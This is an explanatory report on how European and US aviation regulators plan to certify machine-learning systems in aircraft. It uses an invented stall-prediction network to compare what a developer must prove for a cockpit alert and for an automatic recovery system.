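EASA classifies an AI system by how much it takes over from people. EASA (2026), a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, describes four levels, and *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, describes the sub-levels. The examples here are invented.

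| Level | Who decides and acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system processes information in the background, with no link to a decision | Sorting sensor data |
| 1A | The person decides, with a clearer picture of the situation | Highlighting a loss of airspeed |
| 1B | The person decides, with help in choosing | Recommending a lower pitch |
| 2A | The system acts to help the person reach a goal, and the person can override it | Flying a recovery the pilot can cancel |
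| 2B | The system and the person share a goal and divide the work | Handling an engine failure together |
| 3A | The system has full authority, and a person steps in when it raises an alert | A cargo aircraft with a remote supervisor |
| 3B | The system has full authority with no person involved | A cargo aircraft with no supervisor |

These levels measure how much authority a system has, not how much harm it could do. A Level 1 system could contribute to a crash by giving bad advice during take-off, while a Level 3 system that dims the cabin lights could do little harm. Engineers therefore still have to classify each failure by severity, which largely determines how much evidence EASA expects. The level determines much of what the developer must show about the people involved.

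### Learning assurance, from requirements to installation

A learned system might be a frozen model that reads an airliner's recent speed, attitude, control positions and engine power, and predicts whether the pilots will lose control of the aircraft ten seconds later. Loss of control means a stall, a spin or another state in which normal control movements no longer work. Conventional development follows a "V", from requirements down to code on one side and back up through testing on the other. For such a system, EASA adds a second V for the data and the training, making the process W-shaped.

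The developer first sets requirements for what the network must do, how well and in what conditions. For example, it might have to recognise 99 percent of developing losses of control and give at most one unneeded alert in 100,000 flight hours. The conditions in which it must work form its operational design domain. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA uses this domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can't trace the network's output to a written rule, but they can check that the output arose within the declared conditions.

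Defining the domain is difficult. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, notes that developers get no further guidance on this and proposes a standard table for it. The definition has to cover how conditions combine, as well as the range of each one. An airliner can fly at 130 knots and can fly at 35,000 feet, but it would normally stall if it did both at once. The predictor needs to work just outside such combinations, so its developer has to describe the boundary between them and normal flight.

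The developer must show that the data are correct, complete and representative of the domain. They use one part of the data to train the network and another to choose between versions, and keep a third unused until the final test. Each flight should go entirely into one part. If one second of a flight went into the training data and the next into the test data, the network could pass by recognising a situation nearly identical to one it was trained on.

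The completeness standard is hard to meet because dividing each of five conditions into ten bands gives 100,000 combinations, and one flight passes through only a few of them. Real losses of control are so rare that most examples must come from a simulator, which is least reliable in stalls and upsets. The developer can count the simulated cases in each combination, but this doesn't show that the simulated aircraft behaves like the real one.

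The developer records the network's design, the data version and the training settings so that another team can repeat the training and investigators can later identify the exact model on board. This kind of configuration control is already routine for conventional software, but for a learned autopilot it must include the data as well as the code.

**Verification.** Two properties matter most. Robustness means that a small change in the inputs does not cause an unreasonable change in the output, and formal verification can help to prove it. Generalisation means that the network works on flights it has not seen. For a frozen model and *n* independent test flights, one common guarantee is:

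true error rate ≤ error rate in the test + √(ln(1/δ) / (2*n*))

Here δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 10,000 flights and δ at 5 percent, the last term is 1.2 percentage points. With a million flights it is 0.12 points, which is more than 100 times an error rate of 1 in 100,000. The 3/*n* rule gives a tighter limit when the test flights produce no errors, but both calculations assume that the test flights resemble those in service.

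The aircraft's computer may store the network's weights less precisely than the workstation that trained it. If the alert threshold is 0.5, a risk of 0.5004 on the workstation could become 0.4996 on the aircraft, which would then give no alert. The developer must therefore verify the installed version as well as the trained one, and the code that runs the network must go through conventional software assurance. After approval, the operator must monitor for data drift and declining performance.

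EASA managed a research project called MLEAP to find practical ways of meeting these objectives. The researchers studied representative data, generalisation and robustness, assessed methods on aviation examples, and proposed a development process that follows the W. Developers can propose these methods to a regulator, but the project did not establish how much of each kind of evidence would be enough for a function whose failure could be catastrophic.

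### What the pilots need to understand and be able to do

Human oversight has to work in practice. EASA warned in a 2026 paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The crew must have suitable training, alerts, a way to override the system and a way to recover, and their role must be realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. EASA is also concerned about pilots trusting the system too much or too little.

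EASA's Issue 02 treats errors and failures separately. An error might be a pilot misreading the predictor's alert, while a failure might be the predictor losing its airspeed data. A developer who tests only a working system with well-rested pilots would miss many of the situations in which oversight matters.

Pilots need enough information about the system's behaviour to act in the moment, which EASA calls operational explainability. Engineers and accident investigators need development explainability, which includes the recorded inputs, the model version and an analysis of what influenced the output.

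The ten-second predictor has to keep its explanation to the pilots very short. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, a 20-word message would take five seconds to read, half the warning time. "Lower the nose" is quicker to read but gives the pilots almost no basis for judging whether the network is right. EASA expects the amount of explanation to suit the situation, but nobody has published an agreed test for whether a three-word instruction explains enough.

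### The proposals in Europe

EASA published NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that it covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for data-driven systems. The proposal applies to AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them (Level 2).

Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal is supposed to apply the general specifications to individual fields of aviation. An aircraft manufacturer can therefore read the likely requirements but does not yet know exactly how they will fit into the rules for its product.

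The second proposal, planned for 2026, does not appear to have reached public consultation. EASA's numbered proposals for the year cover aerodrome rules (NPA 2026-01), environmental protection (EASA's *NPA 2026-02* (2026)) and specifications for large aeroplanes (NPA 2026-03, on EASA's public consultation list). A consultation limited to selected organisations might not appear on that list.

EASA's Concept Paper is optional in general, and Issue 02 is explicitly not definitive guidance, but it can become a requirement for an individual applicant. EASA can refer to it in a Certification Review Item, a document that records how a particular applicant will deal with a difficult question. According to EASA's AI Roadmap 2.0, the agency was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects in this way, through special conditions.

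Issue 02 includes examples on which EASA and its partners partly tried out the guidelines, among them a visual landing aid from Daedalean, an automatic taxiing system from Boeing, and a system that suggests radio frequencies. None of the aircraft examples is a system that recovers from a stall or an upset.

Proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026), released in June and open for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge) and Level 3 systems. It is the first issue to address controllers like those on the X-62A, which learned by trial and error in a simulator. Such a controller has no fixed set of recorded flights to check for completeness, because its own actions determine which situations it meets in training. The developer must instead justify the simulator, the range of scenarios and the reward.

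According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft also introduces two kinds of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent system does the monitoring instead of a person. This independent system resembles the monitor in run-time assurance and has the same main difficulty, which is that it can only enforce limits someone has defined in advance.

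The draft also includes the idea of a "net safety benefit". Certification normally counts the harm a system could do by failing, but not the accidents it prevents. Under the draft, a system shown to make flying safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower. EASA would not allow the reduction for the most catastrophic failures, and a governance board would judge each case. Developers could also collect evidence in "shadow operations", in which a system runs without affecting the flight. This would work well for an alert, but for a recovery system it would show only when the system would have acted, not how the aircraft would have responded.

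### How the AI Act reaches an aircraft

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The duties it sets for "high-risk" systems include risk management, data governance, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. These duties apply directly to makers of medical software but only indirectly to aircraft.

Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139. It requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when adopting certain rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones that concern AI safety components. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements and wants to use the same framework in other parts of aviation later. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the task, gives the same purpose.

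The arrangement keeps two sets of inspectors from applying two sets of rules to the same autopilot. It also means an aircraft manufacturer cannot learn from the Act's deadlines when its duties begin.

The EU postponed those deadlines in 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Omnibus took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay matters little for a learned autopilot, because its duties depend on when Europe adopts the aviation rules. Until then, the existing airworthiness requirements still apply, so a manufacturer still needs approval to install a network.

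### The United States: general rules and individual projects

The FAA's 2024 roadmap is a plan for developing methods to assure the safety of AI in aviation. Its principles include working within existing aviation requirements and starting with lower-risk uses. It distinguishes learned AI, which is frozen after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in operation. The distinction matters most for systems that learn in operation. A frozen model is easier to assure, but the roadmap does not approve any method for certifying one.

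The FAA does not appear to have issued a general rule or an accepted method for learned flight controls. It has continued technical discussions, including an exchange meeting on AI and machine learning in August 2025. *Does EASA's AI Initiative require immediate FAA Response???*, by the consultancy JDA Aviation Technology Solutions, describes Europe as positioned to set the de facto global standard. This is plausible for manufacturers that sell in both Europe and the United States, since they would prefer to prepare one set of evidence, but the FAA is free to reach different conclusions.

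American applicants use procedures designed for any unusual technology. If existing rules do not adequately cover a novel feature, the FAA can write special conditions, which have the force of a rule for that design. The agency and the applicant use issue papers to settle how the applicant will show compliance. These procedures let a project start before a general rule exists, but other developers may learn little from them because issue papers often contain confidential information.

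Permission to test is easier to obtain than approval for airline service. An experimental certificate allows a company to fly an aircraft such as Merlin's Caravan for research and to show compliance with regulations, but not to carry paying passengers. Such flights show only that the FAA found the test acceptable under its restrictions, which doesn't mean it accepts the software for airline service. Similarly, the runway detector for Xwing's cargo aircraft provided evidence within one FAA certification process, which other applicants can't treat as a precedent for flight control.

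### The missing industry standard

Aviation regulators often rely on standards, such as DO-178C, that engineers from industry and government write together. The standard for learned systems is supposed to be a single text numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE describes *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) as guidelines for developing and assuring aeronautical systems that use machine learning.

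The committee began work in 2019 and published a statement of concerns in 2021 and a taxonomy in 2024. It had not published the standard itself by August 2025, and appears not to have done so since. The delay matters because EASA's Issue 02 relies partly on the committee's progress to fill in its means of compliance.

If the standard is published, the FAA and EASA would each still have to accept it, and either could add conditions or limit its use to less critical functions.

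### Ten seconds' warning, as an alert

Used as a cockpit alert, the predictor would be at Level 1A if it only reported the danger and Level 1B if it recommended a response. Ten seconds is too short for a caution, so it would have to give a red warning, the most urgent kind of alert.

The developer then has to assess two kinds of error. A missed alert leaves the crew with the stall warning and other protections they already have, so it may add little danger unless they have come to rely on the predictor. An unneeded alert could be worse, because a startled pilot might push the nose down close to the ground. If an unneeded alert were classed as a major failure condition, for example, the limit would be 1 in 100,000 flight hours. The developer could test this in about 300,000 hours of shadow operations if no unneeded alerts occurred.

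The pilots' response time is harder to establish. If the network needs half a second of consistent readings and the pilot takes the 5 seconds that designers assume for a collision advisory, 4.5 seconds remain for the aircraft to respond. If the pilot takes 10 seconds, as a Boeing test pilot did in the simulator test of MCAS, no time remains for the aircraft to respond, and the alert is useless. The developer would have to measure response times with ordinary crews who aren't expecting the emergency, including tired crews and crews in cockpits where other alarms are sounding.

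### The same prediction, as automatic recovery

Suppose the manufacturer now connects the same network to the elevators, so that it lowers the nose by itself. The prediction has not changed, but many of the duties have:

| | Alert | Automatic recovery |
|---|---|---|
| EASA level | 1A or 1B | 2 if pilots can really oversee it, otherwise 3 |
| Worst likely error | Crew reacts badly to an unneeded alert | Aircraft dives when nothing is wrong |
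| Severity assumed here | Major | Catastrophic near the ground |
| Usual software level | C | A |
| Evidence about the aircraft | The prediction is right | The prediction is right and the recovery works in a closed loop |
| Evidence about the pilots | They understand the alert and respond in time | They notice the action, understand it and can stop it |
| European guidance | Issue 02 and NPA 2025-07 | Proposed Issue 03 as well, for Level 3 or reinforcement learning |

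The first difficulty is deciding which level applies. The manufacturer might provide a cancel button and describe the system as Level 2. But if the recovery starts three seconds before control is lost and pilots need five seconds to assess it, they can't usefully oversee it. EASA insists that the human role be realistic, so the button alone would probably not qualify the system as Level 2. The available documents do not give a minimum time separating Level 2 from Level 3.

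The reliability requirement also becomes much stricter. If the aircraft spends a tenth of its flight time so low that an unneeded recovery is dangerous, and one in ten of those recoveries causes a crash, then keeping such crashes below one in a billion flight hours allows at most one unneeded recovery in 10 million hours. At ten predictions a second, that is one in 360 billion predictions. Showing this by test would take about 30 million flight hours without an unneeded recovery, 100 times as many as for the alert.

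A conventional monitor could block the recovery below a certain height and so remove the most dangerous errors. But aircraft also stall near the ground, where the system would then offer no protection. The monitor could instead permit a recovery only if separate speed and angle-of-attack sensors also detected a developing stall. This would reduce unneeded recoveries but would also remove much of the lead time that justified using a learned predictor.

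American rules also treat the alert and the automatic recovery differently. The alert must meet section 25.1322. Under section 25.672, automatic flight controls must let pilots initially counter certain failures without exceptional skill or strength, either by switching the system off or by moving the controls in the normal way. The FAA would probably need special conditions or an issue paper to decide how that applies to a network that starts a recovery before the pilots can see any danger.

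In both versions, the usual safety assessment doesn't handle the predictor's mistakes well, because it assigns probabilities to equipment failures but not to software mistakes. A trained network can be wrong in some situations even if its hardware works perfectly and its developers followed every step. Its errors occur at some rate, as equipment failures do, but that rate depends on the flights it encounters. No generally accepted method appears to exist for using test results to show that these errors are as rare per flight hour as a catastrophic failure must be.

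There is also no accepted way to show that simulated losses of control represent real ones well enough. If the network only alerts the pilots, a manufacturer could argue that existing warnings remain available when it is wrong. If the network also recovers the aircraft automatically, that argument covers only the dangers it misses, because a stall warning would not stop it from commanding an unneeded dive.

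### Too burdensome or too loose?

Critics of the European approach worry about its cost. Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports that aviation companies are assessing whether compliance could slow development or weaken their competitive position, amid wider complaints about EU rules on AI. The concern is reasonable for a small company, which would have to document its data, training and human-factors tests before earning anything from the product. However, the report describes expectations and gives no measured costs, and nobody can calculate the full cost until EASA says which methods it will accept.

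Delaying a system that works can also lead to deaths. An alert that prevented ten accidents and caused one would be worth having, although the traditional assessment would count only the one it caused. EASA's "net safety benefit" partly addresses this objection, but it would require manufacturers to estimate how many accidents their systems prevent, and warning systems are hard to evaluate from service records. An overestimate could give a system a weaker assurance level than it needs.

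EASA tries to limit the burden by requiring evidence in proportion to the risk. An organisation that independently checks all of an AI tool's output may not need to qualify the tool. This is sensible for a program that drafts test cases for an engineer to review, but it does little to reduce the burden for an automatic recovery system, because nobody can check the system's output before the aircraft responds.

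There is a stronger case that the current arrangements are too loose about how much authority a learned autopilot has. In the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong argues that an intelligent machine needs rules defining the authority under which it operates, as well as certification. His main subject is air taxis, but the ten-second predictor raises the same problem. Even if a manufacturer showed that its network predicts stalls more accurately than pilots do, a regulator would still have to decide whether the network may push the nose down while a pilot is pulling it up.
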